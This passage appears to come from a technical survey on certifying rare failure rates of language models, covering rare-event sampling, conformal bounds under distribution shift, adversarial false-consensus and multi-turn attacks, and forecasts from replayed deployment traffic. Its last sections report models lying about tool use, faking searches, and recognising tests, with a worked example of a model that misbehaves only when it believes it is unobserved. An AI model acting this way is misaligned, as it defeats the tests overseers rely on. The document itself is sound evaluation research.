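P(s ≥ 4) = P(s ≥ 1) × P(s ≥ 2 | s ≥ 1) × P(s ≥ 3 | s ≥ 2) × P(s ≥ 4 | s ≥ 3).

Four factors of 10% multiply to one in 10,000, and each factor is easy to estimate.

Subset simulation, the version engineers use for structural failures, sets the levels during the run. The tester draws 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that brings the score below the current level. The rules for making changes ensure that, in the long run, the inputs follow the reference distribution restricted to its top 10% by score. Three rounds of this bring the total to 3,700 tests.

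If all the samples were independent, the standard error would be about 19% of the estimate. Direct testing would need about 280,000 tests to match that precision. The real error is larger because inputs with a common ancestor resemble each other.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to prompts, in a method called RareTrap. Changing a prompt slightly is harder than changing a number slightly, so RareTrap starts from 200 random numbers and uses a small language model's vocabulary to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. Nearby sets of numbers then tend to give similar prompts. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on closed models.

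Eshra and colleagues estimated how often a model produces a runaway answer of at least 20,000 tokens. At high reasoning settings, the rate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These estimates depend on the prompt distribution, which changes with the choice of small model whose vocabulary is used. Switching to a different one changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and one Nemotron model's rate fell from 55% to 0.9%. They therefore present the numbers as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates for users. Their estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four settings where they compared the two.

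Splitting requires intermediate levels that lead to the failure. If a system reveals a password on one prompt and has severity 0 on all the others, the scores can't guide the search toward that prompt.

*Weighted ensembles* apply splitting to the answer instead of the prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many answers to one prompt and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies the partial answers that seem likely to fail, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that each group of answers keeps the same total weight.

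Suppose 1,000 partial answers each have a weight of 0.001, and two of them look the most likely to end in failure. The tester turns those two into 500 copies with a weight of 0.000004 each and cuts the other 998 to 500, each with a weight of about 0.002. If five of the copies end in failure and nothing else does, the estimated failure probability is 0.00002.

The original model writes every word, and if the tester misjudges which answers are promising, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. On a small story-writing model, the best way of grouping partial answers was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, while random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient. Liu and colleagues report that their best versions came within 1% to 5% of the reference value for toxic stories, compared with 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues. However, the reference value comes from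 only about 13 toxic stories in a million direct samples, and its 95% interval runs from about half to 1.7 times the stated value, so these differences don't show which method is more accurate.

### Learning where the failures are

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) build a proposal distribution from failures they have already seen. They vary the names and numbers in school maths problems, and count a failure when the majority of several answers is wrong. The failures cluster around particular values. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The method repeatedly samples problems, notes which values appear in the failing ones, and draws those values more often.

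For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, this reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 156 when the majority vote was over 16 answers. With 4 answers per vote, random errors were more common and the factor was 1.1. Most of the other reductions were by factors below 10. Kim and colleagues report reductions only for settings where their 99% intervals contained the true rate in at least 98 of 100 repetitions. They could check this because they had run the models on all of the roughly 100,000 versions of each problem, which a tester who needs the method can't do.

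*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of failures so rare that there are no examples to learn from. The method trains a copy of the model to fail more often, guided by a smoother measure of progress towards failure, and penalises the copy for moving too far from the original. In the main tests, a "failure" is the appearance of particular words in an answer, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For words rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included.

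They could verify such small probabilities because the model assigns the target word an exact probability at every step. Adding these probabilities across ordinary answers, stopping in each answer if the word appears, gives a precise reference value even if the word never appears. A tester could therefore use that sum for these words without a proposal. Harmful advice has no such formula, and nobody has yet verified the method on it at one in a billion.

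In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare outputs without training anything. They repeatedly cut an answer at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version with a preference for extreme scores. They then estimate the original distribution by combining runs with different strengths of this preference. They studied how hard a model's children's stories were to read, and reached levels of difficulty that 4.2 million direct samples had missed. Doubling the run length changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value. Yang and colleagues tried the method on words rarer than about one in 100,000 and found none of them.

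| Method | What is random | Access needed | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Weights | Harmful answers, flattery, made-up facts |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | Text of answers | Runaway length, repetition |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Internal activations | Toxic stories, harmful answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Values in maths problems | Text of answers, correct solutions | Wrong majority votes |
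| Yang and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Weights | Chosen words, profanity |
| Dorman and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Text, and the ability to continue a partial answer | Readability, probability of the text |

### Why a missed region makes a system look safe

In the example of the million prompts and the list of 1,000 suspicious ones, suppose another 90 prompts fail that are not on the list. The true failure probability is now one in 10,000. Only 1% of the tests are drawn from the full million, so 10,000 tests have a 0.9% chance of hitting any of the 90. In the other 99.1% of runs, the tester sees about 99 failures from the list and estimates the failure probability at one in 100,000, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true value is ten times higher.

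In the remaining runs, the tester hits an unlisted failure, which counts as 100 failures because the proposal makes it 100 times less likely than the reference distribution does. That one test raises the estimate to about 1%, which is 100 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the estimator is unbiased. Its true standard error is about 950% of the failure probability, but the tester could almost never tell this from a single run.

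If the tester had drawn every test from the list, the estimate would always be too low.

Inspecting the sample more carefully doesn't help. Testers often check whether a few samples dominate the estimate, and this sample would pass this check because all 99 failures have the same weight. Yang and colleagues use such a check to guide training, but warn that the observed weights can't be used to certify coverage of failures the proposal hasn't produced. Training can make the problem worse, because a proposal that learns one easy way to fail will produce that kind of failure increasingly often and other kinds less often.

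Liu and colleagues measured this kind of error by preparing several methods to estimate how often a model's stories exceeded a high toxicity threshold, then lowering the threshold and reusing the same samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was within 3% of the reference value at the original threshold but 58% too low at the lowest one, where another proposal-based method's estimate was 61% too low. The proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and undersampled the milder ones that now counted as failures. Estimates from weighted ensembles, which sample from the original model, stayed within about 15% of the reference value. A developer would face the same problem if they updated the definition of harm after building a proposal, or if the proposal never covered some kind of harm.

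In the example, only about 100 of the 10,000 tests come from the full million. If none of those reveals an unlisted failure, the certificate can guarantee only that at most 3% of prompts fail, far above the estimate of one in 100,000. A better list wouldn't solve this, because failures that follow no pattern are as hard to find with chosen tests as with random ones.

Importance sampling can improve on this if the tester can prove where failures are possible. Suppose a filter provably blocks all but 1,000 listed prompts, so only those could fail, and together they have 0.1% of the total probability. If 3,000 tests drawn from the list find no failures, the tester can certify that at most 0.1% of the list fails. The overall failure probability is then at most one in a million. Direct sampling would need about three million clean tests to certify the same bound. The smaller number of tests is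 enough only if the proof about the filter is correct.

### Lower bounds that need no such proof

The same estimator does give a valid lower bound. Its value is never negative and its average never exceeds the true failure probability, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true probability. A tester can divide the estimate by 20 and certify, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is at least the result. This holds even if the proposal misses most of the failures, but not for random-walk methods such as that of Dorman and colleagues, whose estimates are correct only in the limit of long runs.

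For example, the 19% risk that Angell and colleagues found for a paraphrase was the highest of 25 estimates, so the tester has to divide it by 500 instead of 20, which leaves a certified risk of at least 0.04%. This bound is loose, but it is still about 400 times the estimate for the original wording.

Nazeri and colleagues get lower bounds that don't depend on chance. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns each possible token a probability, so its possible answers form a tree. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the exact probability of that answer. A tester can explore part of the tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers found so far. If the judge is right about which answers are harmful, this sum is a lower bound on the query risk, and exploring further never lowers it.

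A matching upper bound would have to count the whole unexplored part of the tree as harmful. Suppose the tester has explored answers with a total probability of 60%, including harmful answers totalling 0.002%. The query risk is then between 0.002% and 40.002%. Closing that gap requires exploring a very large number of answers, because even if a model gives its most likely token a 90% chance at every step, its most likely 100-token answer has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000.

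A developer can use a lower bound to stop a release, for instance if the permitted risk is 0.001% and the bound is 0.002%. If the bound is zero, the developer has learned only that the search found nothing harmful.

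## Experiments with shifted and adversarially chosen inputs

A certificate applies to the distribution of the test inputs, but users send a different mix and attackers choose their own. Simple arithmetic bounds some of the resulting error, and experiments measure how much of it occurs with real models.

### How far a certificate stretches

Suppose deployment makes no input more than M times as likely as testing did. Each failing input then adds at most M times its test probability to the failure rate, so

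failure probability in deployment ≤ Mε.

With ε = 0.1% and M = 10, the limit on the failure rate in deployment is 1%. No smaller limit would hold for every such shift, because the inputs that become ten times as common could be the failing ones. A developer who expects M = 10 and wants at most 0.1% failures in deployment must therefore certify a failure rate of at most 0.01% in testing, which takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

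If an input had zero probability in testing, M is infinite and no such bound exists. For example, a tester who draws only English prompts can certify nothing about Welsh ones. A hidden trigger known only to the person who planted it causes nearly the same problem, because its probability in testing is so small that M is extremely large.

Another way to measure a shift is the total variation distance D, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Failure is an event, so the shift raises its probability by at most D, from a bound of ε to a bound of ε + D. Suppose ε is 0.1% and the toy system's bad prompt grows from one in a million to 1% of traffic. Then M is 10,000 and Mε is useless because it exceeds 100%, but D is about 1% and ε + D is about 1.1%. If users instead send only half of the possible prompts, each twice as often, M is 2 and D is 50%,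 so Mε is 0.2% and ε + D is 50.1%.

An attacker doesn't even have to leave the tested distribution. Someone who draws k prompts from it, tries them all and keeps the worst finds a failure with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^k,

which is 63% for ε = 0.001 and k = 1,000. This attack is itself a shift with M = k, because the chosen prompt is one of k draws and so can't be more than k times as likely as in testing.

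The same formula applies to repeating one prompt, with that prompt's query risk in place of ε. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that testers who look only at a model's most likely answer underestimate this risk. In the strongest and most safety-trained models, most of the risk came from prompts whose most likely answer was safe. An attacker who learns from each reply can have a higher chance of success than the formula gives, because later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

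### The coverage gap

Conformal limits lose their guarantee when exchangeability fails, and Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound how much coverage they lose. Let Z be the sequence of N calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the i-th calibration case and the new case trade places. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

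coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(N + 1)) Σ d(Z, Zⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance and the sum runs over the N calibration cases.

The proof extends the ranking argument. An error means that the last position holds one of the highest scores, which make up at most a fraction α of all N + 1 scores. Swapping the last position with position i moves that score to position i. The swap changes the probability of any event by at most d(Z, Zⁱ). The chance of an error is therefore at most the chance that position i of the original sequence holds one of the highest scores, plus d(Z, Zⁱ). Averaged over all positions, the first term is at most α.

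If the data are exchangeable, swapping the new case with a calibration case doesn't change their distribution, so the loss is zero. For independent data, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two cases. A shift of 1% could therefore raise an error rate of 0.1% to 2.1%. If the calibration cases all come from one distribution and only the new case differs, a direct argument reduces this to 1.1%. Barber and colleagues warn that an additive loss can be large compared with a very low target error rate.

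Giving older calibration cases less weight reduces the loss of coverage. The newest case gets weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, for some ρ below 1. If the distribution moves by at most D per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2D/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and D = 0.01%, this bound is two percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that fixed weights do not reduce coverage if the data are exchangeable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies the same idea to losses that vary in size.

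The weights reduce the effective sample size, which matters most for rare failures. With ρ = 0.99, the total weight of all cases never exceeds 100, and the new case, whose score is unknown, accounts for at least 1% of it. The limit is therefore infinite for any α below 1%, even with a billion calibration cases. A finite limit at α = 0.1% requires ρ of at least 0.999, which raises the bound on the loss to 20 percentage points for the same drift. To keep the loss as small as α itself, the drift per step can be at most α²/2, which is one in two million at α = 0.1%.

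The weights work well at ordinary error rates. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states from 3,444 observations made over two and a half years, aiming for intervals that covered 90% of outcomes. Unweighted intervals covered 85.2%, while weighted intervals covered 89.0% and were about 7% wider. When they shuffled the observations, the unweighted intervals covered 89.9%, so changes over time had caused the shortfall. In another test, they used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in voting in the remaining US counties, and unweighted intervals covered only 74.3% of outcomes.

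The bound assumes that at least some calibration cases resemble the new one. Barber and colleagues say that if an attacker sends an input entirely unlike any of these cases, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Reweighting for a known shift

A developer who knows how the mix of inputs will change can choose better weights. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration case by the ratio of its input's probability in deployment to its probability in testing. This restores the coverage guarantee if the system still behaves the same way on any given input.

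Suppose requests about weapons make up 0.1% of tests but 5% of deployment. Each weapons request then has a weight of 50, and every other request has a weight just below 1. When a new weapons request arrives, its unknown score also has a weight of 50. At α = 1%, the upper limit on that score stays infinite until the calibration weights add up to 4,950, which takes about 4,950 tests. Without the shift, 99 tests would have been enough. In general, inputs with the largest weight, M, need about M times as many tests.

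A developer who knows M but not which inputs will become more common can run the ordinary method with error rate α/M. This also takes about M/α tests. However, it applies the stricter limit to every input, while reweighting can apply a looser one to common requests.

Reweighting fails if the ratio used to compute the weights is wrong. It also fails if an attacker can change how the system responds to familiar inputs, because the weights correct only for changes in how often each input appears.

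### Peers that agree on a wrong answer

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested such an attack on systems in which language models read each other's answers. They calibrated four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. The conformal method kept every option whose probability under the model met a threshold, with a target of 90% coverage. Before the test questions, the models saw a made-up conversation in which six messages attributed to other models all recommended the same wrong option.

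Coverage fell to 74% when the peers all gave the same wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when they disagreed or all gave the right answer. The false consensus removed the correct option from the prediction set on about 20% of questions and added it on about 3%.

An attacker can concentrate the damage where few people will notice it. Hu and Su attacked a system that averaged the four models, but only on the 10% of questions where it was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. An attacker can find these questions without knowing the answers, but the made-up peers must still assert a wrong answer, and one picked at random from four options would be correct a quarter of the time.

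The effect carried over to decisions. In one proposed defence, the system acts on its own if the set contains a single option and otherwise asks a human. On questions where the peers had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the averaged system acted on the wrong answer without asking a human 12% of the time. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did so 71% of the time, although it had been the most confident model when answering alone.

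Reweighting changed nothing in these tests because the questions were the same, so every ratio was 1. Counting the conversation as part of the input would make M infinite, because the calibration data contained no such conversations. The attacker could also write a different conversation after seeing the developer's estimate. Calibrating each model separately helped some of them, but three of the four still covered only 61% to 74%, while Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%.

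The only repair that restored 90% coverage was calibrating the system on questions with the false consensus attached. The average set then grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted on its own on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% before the attack. Hu and Su object that a developer who knew which questions were under attack could discard them. A developer could still calibrate with pressure applied to every question as a precaution, but the guarantee would cover only that kind of pressure, and an attacker could try a more persuasive conversation.

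Developers can at least identify vulnerable models by measuring the share of answers that a model changes under pressure. That share predicted the model's loss of coverage fairly well, even across different kinds of questions, while its accuracy and confidence did not.

### A threshold moved to harder questions

A guarantee can also fail without an attacker. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven small models multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence as a number. A model answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise defers to a human. Shen used 200 calibration questions and a Clopper–Pearson bound, corrected for the number of possible thresholds, to certify that at most 20% of the answers a model gives are wrong.

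Thresholds chosen on ARC, a set of school science questions, failed on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the 20% limit on wrong answers, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Only Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B had qualified for a certificate on ARC, so the other three thresholds never had a guarantee. The two Qwen models gave wrong answers 30.8% and 21.3% of the time, respectively.

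Both Qwen models could meet the limit on ARC while answering nearly every question, so their ARC thresholds filtered out almost nothing and let them answer 99.8% of the TruthfulQA questions too. Rescaling the stated confidence for the new questions still left Llama-3.1-8B about 30 points over the limit, since rescaling changes the confidence values but not which answers the model is most confident about.

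Shen concludes that each model needs its own certificate for each task, which means labelling 200 more questions every time. This requirement may also rule out using the model. On TruthfulQA, only Qwen2.5-14B qualified, answering 44% of the questions and getting 14% of those wrong. With a 10% limit, no model qualified on either set. Even a valid certificate averages over the questions in the set, so an attacker could send only those that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

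### Correcting errors as they arrive

If the shift is unknown, the developer can keep adjusting the limit during deployment. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a simple rule, called adaptive conformal inference. The system has a working error rate a, which starts at a₁. After each case it replaces a by

a + γ(α − e),

where e is 1 if the case exceeded the limit and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the steps. Errors lower a and make the system more cautious, while successes make it slightly less so. If a drops below zero, the system allows for every outcome and can't make an error until a recovers.

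Adding up the changes over T cases shows that the number of errors is at most

αT + a₁/γ + 1.

With α, γ and a₁ all set to 0.01, at most 102 of 10,000 cases exceed the limit. This holds for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an attacker who watches the system.

The attacker can still choose where those 102 errors fall. For example, they could send 9,900 harmless prompts with severity 0, each of which makes the system a little less cautious, and then about 100 harmful ones that all exceed the limit. The error rate over the whole period would be 1%, as guaranteed, but close to 100% on the harmful prompts.

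The rule also requires somebody to check every case afterwards. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs far fewer checks. For each prompt, the system either outputs a set of possible labels, with no feedback on whether the set was right, or gets the correct label from a human. It requests human labels at random and uses them to estimate how well each of several thresholds would have done.

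One experiment used a small language model as a safety monitor, trained only on ordinary prompts, that labels prompts as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 79% on 8,584 ordinary test prompts and 59% on 6,404 adversarial prompts, which disguise risky requests by rewording them.

With a caution setting of 75% and 64 possible thresholds, the sets for adversarial prompts contained the correct label 72% of the time and averaged about three of the 14 labels. The system consulted a human on 5% of the prompts. Adaptive conformal inference achieved the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets, but it received the correct label for every prompt.

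The guarantee is much weaker than the results. For T prompts and m thresholds, average coverage is at least the caution setting minus

(2√(ln m) + 1)/T^(1/3).

In this test, that is 48%. With 32 thresholds, a 99% guarantee would take more than 100 million prompts even at the most cautious setting, where the system could meet the guarantee by listing all 14 labels every time.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker fixes all the prompts in advance. The attacker can know the monitor's weights and the algorithm but cannot react to what the system does. The test met this assumption because the adversarial prompts came from an existing dataset. Skalse and colleagues leave to future work attackers who reword a prompt after each refusal.

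### Guarantees for a specified set of changes

Robust conformal prediction gives a guarantee for the next input rather than for the average over time, but only against changes that the developer specifies. For example, the developer may assume that an attacker can alter up to two characters of the prompt. For each calibration prompt, the developer finds the highest severity over all allowed alterations, then sets the limit from these highest scores in the usual way. The highest scores are exchangeable if the unaltered prompts are, so the severity for the next prompt stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − α, whichever allowed alteration the attacker picks.

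This raises the developer's limit, for example by about 0.2 if the worst alteration adds 0.2 to most severity scores. Finding the worst alteration is also hard. If each character can be any of 95 symbols, a 200-character prompt has about 176 million variants that differ from it in at most two characters. A search could miss the worst one, so a valid guarantee requires a proved upper bound on the highest score.

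An attacker who goes outside the specification can reword the whole request, which often changes the query risk by orders of magnitude. Hu and Su point out that defences of this kind can't detect their attack either, because it doesn't change the question.

Other methods specify the attack algorithm instead of the set of changes. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) certifies image classifiers against a named algorithm that may change an image by at most a fixed amount. The developer lists the settings an attacker might use, such as the number and size of the algorithm's steps. For each setting, a statistical test checks whether the attack would turn correct answers into wrong ones on more than 10% of images. The classifier gets a certificate only if it passes for every setting.

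Requiring the classifier to pass at all 100 settings needs no correction for multiple tests, unlike picking the best of 100 candidates. If one setting is too damaging, the classifier can get a false certificate only by passing the test for that setting, which has probability at most β. With 1,000 images and β = 5%, the most damaging setting can succeed on about 80 of them.

Trying every setting takes a lot of computation, so PROSAC uses earlier results to decide which setting to try next. With this search, the proof requires a stricter threshold for passing, but the theorem doesn't give the constants needed to calculate it. In one comparison with 100 settings, the search gave more conservative results than trying all of them, once it had run long enough.

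Feng and colleagues tested nine image classifiers. Within each family, larger models resisted attacks better than smaller ones. Attacks that used the model's weights did more harm than black-box attacks while changing the images less. The method limits the chance of approving an unsafe model but not the chance of rejecting a safe one.

The certificate doesn't cover larger changes to the image. Feng and colleagues fix the size of the change because no model could be safe against changes of unlimited size. The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that use a better algorithm to find harmful changes of the permitted size. For example, a classifier with masked gradients could pass the test against an attack that follows gradients but fail against one that doesn't need them.

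### Conversations with many turns

Most tests use a single question, although users hold conversations. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions and spread the possible answers over several turns. Accuracy and the ability to resist wrong suggestions fell by up to 30% on average, and by 65% in some models. Attackers can use the same weakness. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe even though a filter approves each message separately.

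One solution is to count a whole conversation as a single test, as Wang and colleagues did. *Lumos* includes a version with seven prepared questions and three turns. The result is valid for an attacker with those limits, but a real attacker could ask other questions or continue past the third turn.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) aim for a bound that holds for every attacker who alters each message by at most five characters, including attackers who adapt to the conversation so far. If the model stays safe on each turn with probability at least p, whatever such an attacker does, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. For p = 95%, the bound is 60% after ten turns and 8% after fifty.

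To improve on this, they group similar conversations into clusters and bound the risk of staying in a cluster separately from the risk of moving to another. This helps if conversations rarely change clusters and are safer when they don't. They also estimate the chance that a conversation is still safe after a turn and not much closer to becoming unsafe. The table compares their bounds with the share of 100 test conversations in which the model stayed safe throughout, as requests gradually became more harmful.

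| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

I would not call these bounds certificates. The theorems require the model's safety under the worst alteration in the worst state of the conversation, but Liu and colleagues estimate it from 100 random samples per cluster, which measure average safety. The published figures also conflict with the formulas. The combined bound cannot exceed the cluster bound, because it equals the cluster bound multiplied by a factor of at most 1, but for Llama-2-7B over five turns the paper reports a combined bound of 36% and a cluster bound of 34%.

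The small samples would weaken the bounds even if average and worst-case safety were the same. If all 100 sampled replies were safe, the 95% lower confidence limit on safety per turn would be 97%, so the bound over ten turns could be no higher than 74%.

The test results are weak evidence that the bounds hold, because the attacks followed fixed templates and didn't react to the model's replies. Real attackers write new messages instead of altering a few characters. Liu and colleagues cite an automated attack of this kind that succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against leading models.

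## Checking predictions against records from deployment

Once a system is in use, its developer can count failures among real users and compare the result with what the tests predicted. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Driverless cars have a much longer record. Software engineers showed in the 1990s that even a very long record can prove little about extremely rare failures.

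### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment Simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested, starts with conversations that users had with the current model. It picks a user's message at random, keeps the conversation up to that message, and has the new model write the next reply. A language model grader checks that reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies.

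The reference distribution is therefore recent traffic, so nobody has to guess what users will ask. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. It excluded conversations with attached files, as well as traffic from business accounts, the API, and users who don't let OpenAI learn from their data. The measured rates may not apply to these groups.

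The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concerned misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results. The same graders produced both the forecast and the final count, so the two can agree perfectly even if the graders miss half of all failures.

### How close the forecasts came

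Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. Williams and colleagues registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the revised forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
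|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, including retrospective ones for earlier models. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

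The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations corresponds to three or four cases in 200,000, roughly the number of conversations available from GPT-5.2. If the true rate were 35 per 100,000, chance would rarely if ever produce so few cases. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two. All five were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

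To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the users were the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues mainly blame the software that generated the replies, which differed from the version serving real users, and say they have since fixed this.

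The simplest alternative forecast is that nothing will change. Deployment Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but did no better overall on the registered score, which measures how surprising the observed counts would be under each forecast. A second baseline used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a standard test built from prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers converted its results into predicted rates by fitting them to the records of earlier models. Deployment Simulation beat this baseline on 6 of 9 behaviours, with a p-value of 0.047. But the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the baseline's estimates after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

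The simulation beat the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues report that, across three releases, the simulation predicted the direction of changes this large in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict a direction. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and so can't use the simulation only for those, but a no-change forecast can never warn of an increase.

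Rates also drift while a model is in use. In the earlier GPT-5 deployments, the typical variation within one deployment was larger than the typical change from one version to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' instructions. Outside auditors have the further problem that they can't see the traffic. Replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

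### Rare failures and deliberate ones

OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate the method can forecast at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time, so the forecast is mostly noise. If a system writes a billion replies a day, a failure slightly rarer than one in 200,000 would still happen almost 5,000 times daily.

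The study contains one statement close to a certificate. An automated search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations looked for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour and found none. If the search always detects a kind that occurs at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds, the chance of missing any with a rate of at least 0.00286% is at most 5%. This is because a kind with exactly that rate would occur 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

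The weak point is the assumption that the search never misses a kind with ten cases. The only evidence for it is that the search would have found calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and the search might miss a subtler deception. Detecting some kinds of deception also depends on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning.

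Attackers pose a different problem from rarity because they adapt to the model's replies. The replayed conversations include attacks on the old model, in which the attacker responded to that model's refusals. The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so no attacker can respond to it. Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but those forecasts concerned ordinary traffic. Jailbreaks invented after the release do not appear in the old conversations, however many the developer replays.

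### Models that recognise tests

Users and attackers can make deployment differ from testing, and so can the model if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when it was being tested.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise. They gave GPT-5.2 full records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that it classified 5.1% of the records from simulated deployment as tests. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

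Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a conversation as a test, and misbehaves in 1% of other conversations. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, its failure rate in testing is 0.01%, and it has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If it passes, the tester certifies a failure rate of at most 0.1%. Suppose it also misclassifies 5.4% of conversations in deployment as tests. It then fails in 0.95% of all conversations in deployment.

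Inputs that the model classifies as real are about 95 times as common in deployment as in testing, so the density-ratio bound would raise the certified limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to at least 9.5%. If the model correctly classified every test input as a test, no number of tests could establish a limit on its failure rate in deployment.

The example assumes that the model acts on what it recognises. GPT-5.2's answers to a direct question don't show that it does, or even that it thinks about tests while working. Its written reasoning is better evidence. Monitors flagged statements that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about graders or oversight, which the researchers call metagaming, appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The monitors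 also flagged such reasoning as affecting the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. In the simulation, all three measures of test recognition stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations.

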